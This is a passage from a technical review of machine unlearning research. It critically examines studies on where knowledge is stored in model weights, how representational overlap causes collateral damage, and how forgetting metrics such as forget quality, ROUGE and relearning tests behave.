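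We should expect a threshold even if the edit acts linearly inside the model. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 5, its nearest rival has a logit of 1, and the full step lowers the correct token's logit by 6. A third of the way through the step, the lead has shrunk from 4 to 2, but the model still gives the correct token a probability of 88%. At two thirds, the logits are equal, and just past that point the written answer changes. Models trained on TOFU give nearly all the answers with probabilities near 99%, so many of the answers may change at about the same point. An image classifier with an accuracy of 65% already has many images close to the decision boundary, which would explain why accuracy in *Platonic Task Arithmetic* fell from the start.

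Cheng and Amiri also found that some measures of forgetting improved before others. On MUSE, the model stopped reproducing passages word for word before it stopped answering questions about their content. On TOFU, ROUGE on the forget set improved before forget quality did. They describe this pattern as suppression followed by unlearning.

The measures could produce part of this order. Forget quality is a p-value, which stays near zero until two distributions are close. With 200 questions per model, shrinking the largest gap between the distributions from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 raises the p-value from about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.27. The MUSE result avoids this problem because both of its measures use ROUGE, but a passage is much longer than an answer. If every token has a 98% chance of being right, a three-token answer is entirely right 94% of the time and a 50-token passage only 36% of the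 time. Recitation would therefore disappear first even if the memory weakened uniformly rather than in two separate stages.

Either way, λ does not measure how much knowledge has gone. The first half of the step may change almost no answers and the last tenth may change most of them, so one has to find the right strength by testing. A search that stops when the model no longer recites a text will stop too early. Further training may also easily restore the knowledge if the model is only just past the point where its answers change. In the logit example, the full step leaves the correct token's logit only 2 below its rival's, so training only has to close that gap.

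There may be no single direction that removes a fact, either. Cheng and Amiri interpolated linearly between the weights of unlearned models and those of models retrained without the forget set. For most methods, the measures of forgetting varied along the line even when both ends had similar utility, and only NPO connected smoothly. They take this as evidence that most methods forget by a different mechanism from retraining. For example, the strength of an answer might be the product of two weights, both 1 at first. One model forgets by setting the first weight to zero, and another by setting the second to zero. Halfway between these models, both weights are 0.5 and their product is 0.25, so a quarter of the answer's strength returns even though both models had lost it.

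Other measures can vary along a path even where recall stays low. Along the path between two RMU models trained on the MUSE news articles, recall hardly changed, but the PrivLeak score ranged from about −100 to 100.

Cheng and Amiri suggest averaging several models along a curved path between two unlearned ones. This lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 24.1% with NPO to 21.5%. They count the drop as better forgetting, but guessing scores 25%, so both models were already at chance. The averaged model also resisted relearning better than ordinary NPO. However, they tested relearning with general Wikipedia text, and such text restored much less knowledge than related hazardous material did in tests by Sondej and colleagues.

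## Controlled tests of location and overlap

Every method so far has to infer from a finished model where the unwanted knowledge lies and how much structure it shares with the retained knowledge. A few groups have instead built models in which they chose the location or controlled the overlap. Their experiments test two assumptions behind the search for directions, that an edit works better if it changes the weights that store the unwanted knowledge and that shared structure inside the model causes the damage to retained knowledge.

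### Facts trained into a tenth of the model

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested the popular approach of finding the weights most relevant to the forget set and changing only those. The study selected weights by value vector, where the value vectors vᵢ are the rows of an MLP layer's second weight matrix. The layer turns a token's activation into coefficients mᵢ and outputs Σ mᵢvᵢ. Lee and colleagues ranked the value vectors by three published methods (Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE) and ran NPO on only the top tenth to remove 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors. On both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, a randomly chosen tenth gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than the top tenth from any of the rankings.

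The rankings may have been wrong, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew which value vectors held the knowledge to be forgotten. They first trained the ideal model on the retained authors alone, using all its weights. They then picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forgotten authors while changing only those vectors. They unlearned the forgotten authors either by changing only the same vectors or by changing only a different random 10%.

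Their trade-off score uses extraction strength, which is high if the model can complete an answer after seeing only a short piece of it. They plot retention against forgetting as unlearning proceeds and measure the area under the curve. They also report log forget quality when utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. Higher is better for both measures. Each cell lists two scores, first for the other region and then for the true one, averaged over five runs.

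| | Llama, trade-off | Llama, forget quality | OLMo2, trade-off | OLMo2, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 / 0.593 | −10.3 / −10.0 | 0.609 / 0.605 | −13.9 / −13.8 |
| NPO | 0.625 / 0.619 | −9.5 / −8.6 | 0.638 / 0.639 | −14.2 / −14.3 |
| DPO | 0.497 / 0.492 | −13.3 / −13.6 | 0.561 / 0.568 | −13.6 / −13.5 |
| RMU | 0.506 / 0.502 | −13.8 / −13.6 | 0.437 / 0.439 | −13.0 / −13.6 |

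The true region did better in 9 of the 16 comparisons, and every p-value was above 0.3. High p-values from five runs don't prove the two regions are equally good, and forget quality varied a lot between runs. But the average trade-off scores never differed by more than 0.007, so any advantage in that measure is small. Removal was also only partial in every case, since the best forget quality was −8.6, far below the usual threshold of −1.3.

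Changing weights other than those that training changed can work because an MLP adds up its value vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient. Suppose a question about a forgotten author gives two value vectors the coefficients 1 and 2, and training on that author raised the output by 4 through the first vector. Lowering the second vector's contribution by 2 per unit of its coefficient cancels this, since 4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 0. A reworded question with the coefficients 1 and 1 would still get 4 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 2, half the original effect. With more value vectors to adjust, the edit can cancel the effect on more questions.

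Lee and colleagues found this kind of compensation in practice. They trained Llama to match the ideal model's MLP outputs layer by layer. Changing the other region reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the true one, even though it left the original change in the weights. Their measures all score the model's outputs, so they can't be used to distinguish cancellation from removal.

### Personal data hidden in scattered weights

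In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) designed a testbed to make that distinction. They continued pre-training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the individual weights in all but the last two layers, excluding the input embeddings and normalisation weights. Text about a person could change only their group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models memorised too little to be useful.

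Three of the groups supply the forget set and three the retain set, so the forgotten details entered through about 15% of the eligible weights. The questions are about a person's email address, phone number, birth city or driver's licence number. For each kind of detail, the testbed has 100 people to forget and 100 to retain.

Boglioni and colleagues score precision by AUROC, which here is the chance that a weight inside the forget region ranks higher on a measure of editing than a weight outside it. If an edit changes two weights inside by 5 and 1 and two outside by 2 and 0, the inside weight has the larger change in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. An indiscriminate edit scores 0.5. The measure can be the size of the change, how far it reverses the injected change, or how it differs from the same method's change to a control model. They report whichever measure gives each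 method its highest score.

They tested SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method that projects its weight changes into the null space of preserved knowledge. For comparison, they ran OracleGrad, their name for gradient difference with access to the true forget region. The table shows the results for email addresses. The memorisation figures are the percentage of answer tokens that the model still predicts correctly on the forget and retain sets.

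| | 1B, forget / retain | 1B, MMLU change | 1B, precision | 7B, forget / retain | 7B, MMLU change | 7B, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 / 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 | 37.1 / 69.2 | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 / 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 | 1.6 / 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 / 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 | 9.8 / 100.0 | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 / 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 | 1.6 / 100.0 | −1.5 | 0.911 |

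Precision hardly varied with the kind of detail. It was 0.500 or 0.501 for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, and between 0.512 and 0.516 for SimNPO. OracleGrad scored high by design, since it could not change anything outside the region.

On the larger model, MemFlex lowered the probabilities of the retained answers to almost zero, while OracleGrad kept them at 99.9%. Token accuracy doesn't show this difference because the retained tokens were still the model's most likely choices after MemFlex, though only barely. By that measure, MemFlex seems to forget and retain as well as OracleGrad, even though its precision is at chance level.

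Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the forgotten details would come back by briefly training the unlearned models to answer questions about other people. They then counted how many of the 100 forgotten people's details leaked in 200 attempts. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as OracleGrad did, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the larger model. AlphaEdit had left many of the details in place before the attack, so its leaks are weak evidence of relearning.

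Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both training loss and location. The comparison lacks a control that applies the same gradient difference to an equally large set of weights outside the forget region. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that targeting the true location had no benefit in the outputs. Running this attack on models unlearned in each of their two regions would show whether the true location makes removal last longer.

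The precision score also suits some methods better than others. A rank-one edit baᵀ changes the weight in row i and column j by bᵢaⱼ, so it changes whole rows and columns together and can't target weights scattered at random. Judged by the size of its changes, any low-rank edit would score about 0.5, however completely it removed the knowledge, though it could still score higher by reversing the injected change. In early trials, Boglioni and colleagues also used regions made of whole attention heads and neurons, and the models memorised about as much. A testbed built that way would be fairer to methods that edit along directions.

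AlphaEdit's failure is more relevant to finding directions. During tuning, Boglioni and colleagues found that it could not separate forgotten from retained people when the questions had the same format, because the activations for the two sets lay largely in the same subspace. More aggressive settings lowered the scores on both sets almost equally. On the larger model, they also computed the protected subspace from Wikipedia alone, without the retained people.

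The forget and retain sets always cover different kinds of details, because some methods did badly when both sets covered the same kind. When the target is email addresses, a method could therefore do well by suppressing all of them. The retain score wouldn't reveal this, since the retain set would include no questions about retained people's email addresses.

### Choosing weights by the effect of the update

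In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also separate finding the knowledge from choosing where to edit. They taught models synthetic facts through known sets of weights. A score for locating the facts identified those weights with an AUROC of 0.981, but the storage location was the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 facts. Editing through LoRA was better for 35 of the 36, so the experiment may mostly show that LoRA edits were stronger, whatever the location.

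Their alternative ranks groups of weights by the predicted effect of the unlearning step itself. For each group, they estimate what a small step confined to that group would do to forgotten, retained, protected and neutral data. The score is

(forgetting − the larger of the retained and protected damage) / (size of the neutral change + a small constant)

with negative damage counted as zero. Ignoring the constant, a group with a forgetting effect of 5, damage of 1 and 2, and a neutral change of 1 scores 3. A group with stronger forgetting, 10, but damage of 8 and a neutral change of 2 scores only 1. This is also a contrast between forget and retain data, but it compares the effects of an update rather than average activations. The choice depends on the loss. On questions derived from TOFU, the groups selected for NPO and SimNPO had a Jaccard overlap (shared groups divided by all groups in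 either selection) of only about 0.14.

On the LACUNA models, combining the score with a check partway through training beat selected rival methods in all six comparisons that used NPO or SimNPO. The margins, measured as forgetting minus collateral damage, were 0.43 to 0.85 with NPO and 0.50 to 0.57 with SimNPO. With gradient difference, several methods that used a fixed choice of weights did better.

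Qian and colleagues achieved these gains in unlearning by choosing weights according to what the update would do. The gains can't come from finding where the model had stored the facts, because each group is a whole column of an MLP matrix, while LACUNA's forget region is scattered over single weights. Every column therefore contains roughly the same share of that region.

### Saliency masks in image classifiers

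SalUn, the random-label method that changes only some weights, picks the "salient" ones, those with the largest gradients on the forgotten class. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested what this selection adds. They removed one class at a time from a ResNet-18 classifier, using ten classes each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and three seeds. They compared changing the salient half of the weights, a random half, and all of them, keeping everything else the same.

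On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero in all three versions. Habbati and colleagues then averaged the activations of five images from that class and classified other images by the nearest class average. This recovered 93.2% of the forgotten images after SalUn, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% without a mask, compared with 41.5% for a retrained model. A new linear classifier also gave nearly identical results for the three versions on both datasets. Habbati and colleagues tested for equivalence within five percentage points, which gives stronger evidence that the versions perform similarly than high p-values alone would. The nearest-average results on CIFAR-100 were too noisy to show whether the versions were equivalent.

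Habbati and colleagues also measured how much the masks depend on the class. Masks for different CIFAR-10 classes had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.397. The overlap between a class's mask and one computed from the retained classes was almost the same, at 0.395. Two random halves of the weights have an expected overlap of 1/3, because they share a quarter of all the weights and together cover three quarters. They conclude that the masks carry very little information specific to the forgotten class.

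Low overlap between the masks for different classes doesn't by itself show that the selection is arbitrary, because weights that mattered only for cats would also overlap little with weights that mattered only for trucks. Computing each mask twice, from separate images of the same class, would show whether the selection is specific or arbitrary. When Habbati and colleagues kept the same images but scrambled their labels, the overlap was 0.674, so the images do shape the mask. A random mask worked just as well, which is better evidence against saliency than the low overlap.

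Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence to the concentration of the gradient in late layers. On CIFAR-10, the last two blocks and the output layer accounted for about 92% of the gradient's squared length, and the retain gradient was similarly concentrated. But the last block and output layer alone contain about 75% of the network's weights and accounted for about 83% of the squared length, so the concentration is mild relative to the number of weights.

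They tested the explanation by freezing that last part of the network and editing only the earlier layers. The table shows the percentage of the forgotten class that each test could still recover.

| | CIFAR-10, new linear classifier | CIFAR-10, nearest average | CIFAR-100, new linear classifier | CIFAR-100, nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 98.0 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 25.5 |
| Earlier layers only | 96.8 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 59.0 |
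| Retrained | 91.8 | 41.5 | 87.4 | 25.5 |

The model's own accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, so editing late layers isn't necessary to lower it. On CIFAR-100, editing late layers lowered the nearest-average score to the retrained model's level, but a linear classifier could still separate the class. An audit using only the nearest-average test would have missed this.

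Habbati and colleagues also built a mask from the difference between the average forget and retain gradients, the weight-space counterpart of a contrast-derived direction. This mask was no more class-specific and selected even more weights in the last block. They tested it on only one class with one seed, so the result is weak evidence at best. The study covers one architecture and two datasets of small images.

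### Six models with graded overlap

Testing overlap requires changing the model while keeping the data and the unlearning method the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* with six language models, each with 254 million weights and trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an adjacent set, and everything else was the retain set.

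One controlled test used selective gradient masking (SGTM), a training technique that confines a topic to a small part of the network. In each of the 16 layers, the test reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. Biology articles update only the weights in these reserved parts. For a random 10% of the other articles, SGTM switches the reserved parts off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole network as usual.

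The six models differ in how long SGTM was active. One was trained without it, one with it throughout, and the others with it for only the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training. SGTM's inventors delete the reserved weights after training to remove the topic, but Wybitul and colleagues left them in place and ran ordinary unlearning methods that used no information about them.

To measure separation, they averaged the final-layer activations over each of 1,024 sampled texts per topic set and scaled the averages to length one. They compared the resulting clouds of points with three measures:

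- the variance entanglement score, which compares the spread within the sets with the distance between them;
- maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of the two clouds after a nonlinear transformation;
- a sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the clouds onto 512 random directions and averages the squared distance needed to move one projected cloud onto the other.

All three showed biology separating further from the retain set the longer SGTM was used, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. The models are therefore closer to two groups than to an even scale. Biology also separated from the adjacent topics, by about two thirds as much. The retain and adjacent sets also moved apart, but three to four times less, probably because medical and chemical articles contain unlabelled biology.

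Wybitul and colleagues then raised the loss on biology by 0.4 with each of three methods and compared how much the loss on retained text rose. The methods were weighted gradient ascent, RMU, and weight divergence regularisation (WDR), which trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. Under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the rise was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the model trained without SGTM. Under WDR it was about 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped.

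The gradient rule ties damage to the overlap between retained and forget activations, which explains how separation could have this effect. For activations of length one, lowering the cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the damage by a factor of four. This calculation covers only one layer and one step, and the paper doesn't report the similarities between its activations, but it shows that moderate separation can make a large difference.

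The one clear exception is the model with 20% SGTM under RMU. It did about as well as the most separated models, although it was in the less separated group by these measures. The measures use the final layer, while RMU pushes activations at layer 7, so they may not reflect a change at that layer. RMU also did very little damage to any of the models, which makes it harder to rank them.

The adjacent topics are a harder test because no unlearning method trained on them. Under weighted gradient ascent, the model without SGTM again lost about four times as much as the most separated group. Under WDR, the average losses followed the expected order, but their error ranges overlapped. Under RMU, the losses followed no clear order.

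Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change overlap alone, because a different training procedure may alter other properties too. For example, SGTM also changes where biology knowledge is stored, by sending it to reserved weights. Lee and colleagues found little benefit from editing the true region, but they didn't test whether knowledge in a small, dedicated region is easier to remove than knowledge spread across the network. The models also started with different losses, so the same rise of 0.4 may correspond to removing different shares of their biology knowledge. Even with these limits, comparing these models gives better evidence that overlap causes damage than comparing unlearning methods on one fixed model. The results support RepSelect's claim that shared structure causes collateral damage, but they don't test its choice of directions.

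### Well-connected facts

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025, since revised) studied existing models and measured connections in text instead of inside the neural network. The researchers linked Harry Potter characters who appear together in the books, and did the same for US senators in Wikipedia. A question scores high if it names entities close to the most prominent ones. Each mention adds 0.85 raised to the number of steps, so a direct neighbour adds 0.85 and an entity three steps away adds 0.61.

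The test used 1,200 questions per domain and four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. Before unlearning, the correlation between a fact's connectedness score and correct recall averaged between 0.39 and 0.51 across the models and domains. After WHP, a method that trains the model to give generic continuations, it fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing retained outputs, it became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, meaning that more connected facts were less likely to be recalled correctly.

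Gradient ascent could produce this reversal because its update sums over many forget texts, so it is strongest in the directions they share. A fact connected to many other forgotten facts would then be damaged more. These connections are between facts within the forgotten domain, whereas Wybitul and colleagues varied the separation between forgotten and retained topics. A fact can have many connections within the forgotten domain and few to retained topics, or the reverse. The negative correlations also explain only 2% to 6% of the variation in recall.

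Shah and colleagues claim that the relationship is causal because rewriting the questions changed recall in the expected direction. Under gradient ascent, adding named entities to poorly connected questions lowered recall from 13% to 4%, while removing them from well-connected questions raised it from 37% to 62%. But before the rewriting, recall was higher for the well-connected questions, contrary to the negative correlation. The rewriting also doesn't isolate the effect of the connections, because naming a character or a bill gives the model more information and changes the wording.

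In another comparison, phrasing questions as if an authority were asking raised their average connection score. It also raised recall after gradient ascent in all eight combinations of model and domain. If more connections reduced recall, recall should have fallen, unless the phrasing itself had a stronger effect in the other direction. The study is good evidence that unlearning methods change which facts leak, but weak evidence about why.

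### Consequences for contrast-derived directions

The null results on location and the positive result on overlap are compatible. A random tenth of an MLP's coefficients usually preserves the angles between activations fairly well, if no small group of coefficients dominates. Suppose a forget activation and a retained activation each have 10,000 coefficients and a squared length of 100, and their dot product is 20. In a random tenth of the coefficients, the squared lengths fall to about 10 and the dot product to about 2, so the cosine similarity stays near 0.2. Choosing a different tenth therefore barely changes how selectively an update can respond to the forget set, although choosing directions with less overlap can change it.

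These results favour methods that control the input side of an edit, such as null-space projection and RepSelect, over methods that search for the right individual weights. They don't show that contrasting forgotten and retained data finds the right directions. AlphaEdit, the only null-space method tested, failed because the shared question format filled the same subspace in both sets of data. Subtracting one set's average from the other's would cancel a shared format, but the resulting direction could still reflect the difference between email addresses and licence numbers.

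None of these experiments tested DOGE, FALCON, SRMU, CLReg, UUE, COP, ReGLU, FILA, VILA, RepSelect, UNLEARN or task-vector negation. Lee and colleagues and Wybitul and colleagues ran RMU, whose target is random. Shah and colleagues say they did not test representation editing. So no one has yet tested whether a contrast-derived direction isolates knowledge in a case where the correct answer was known.

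The existing models would allow such a test. Lee and colleagues have the weights from before and after the model learned the authors to be forgotten, and the difference between them is the change this learning caused. One could measure what share of that change lies along the directions that ReGLU or RepSelect picks, and what share lies along directions from an equally large group of retained authors. If the two shares were similar, the method's directions would capture what TOFU authors have in common.

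The six Wikipedia models would allow another controlled test. A contrast that separates the forget and retain sets should outperform gradient difference by the most in the models with the greatest overlap, where ordinary updates do the most damage. If it helped only in the models where SGTM had already separated biology, it would depend on a separation that ordinary training doesn't provide.
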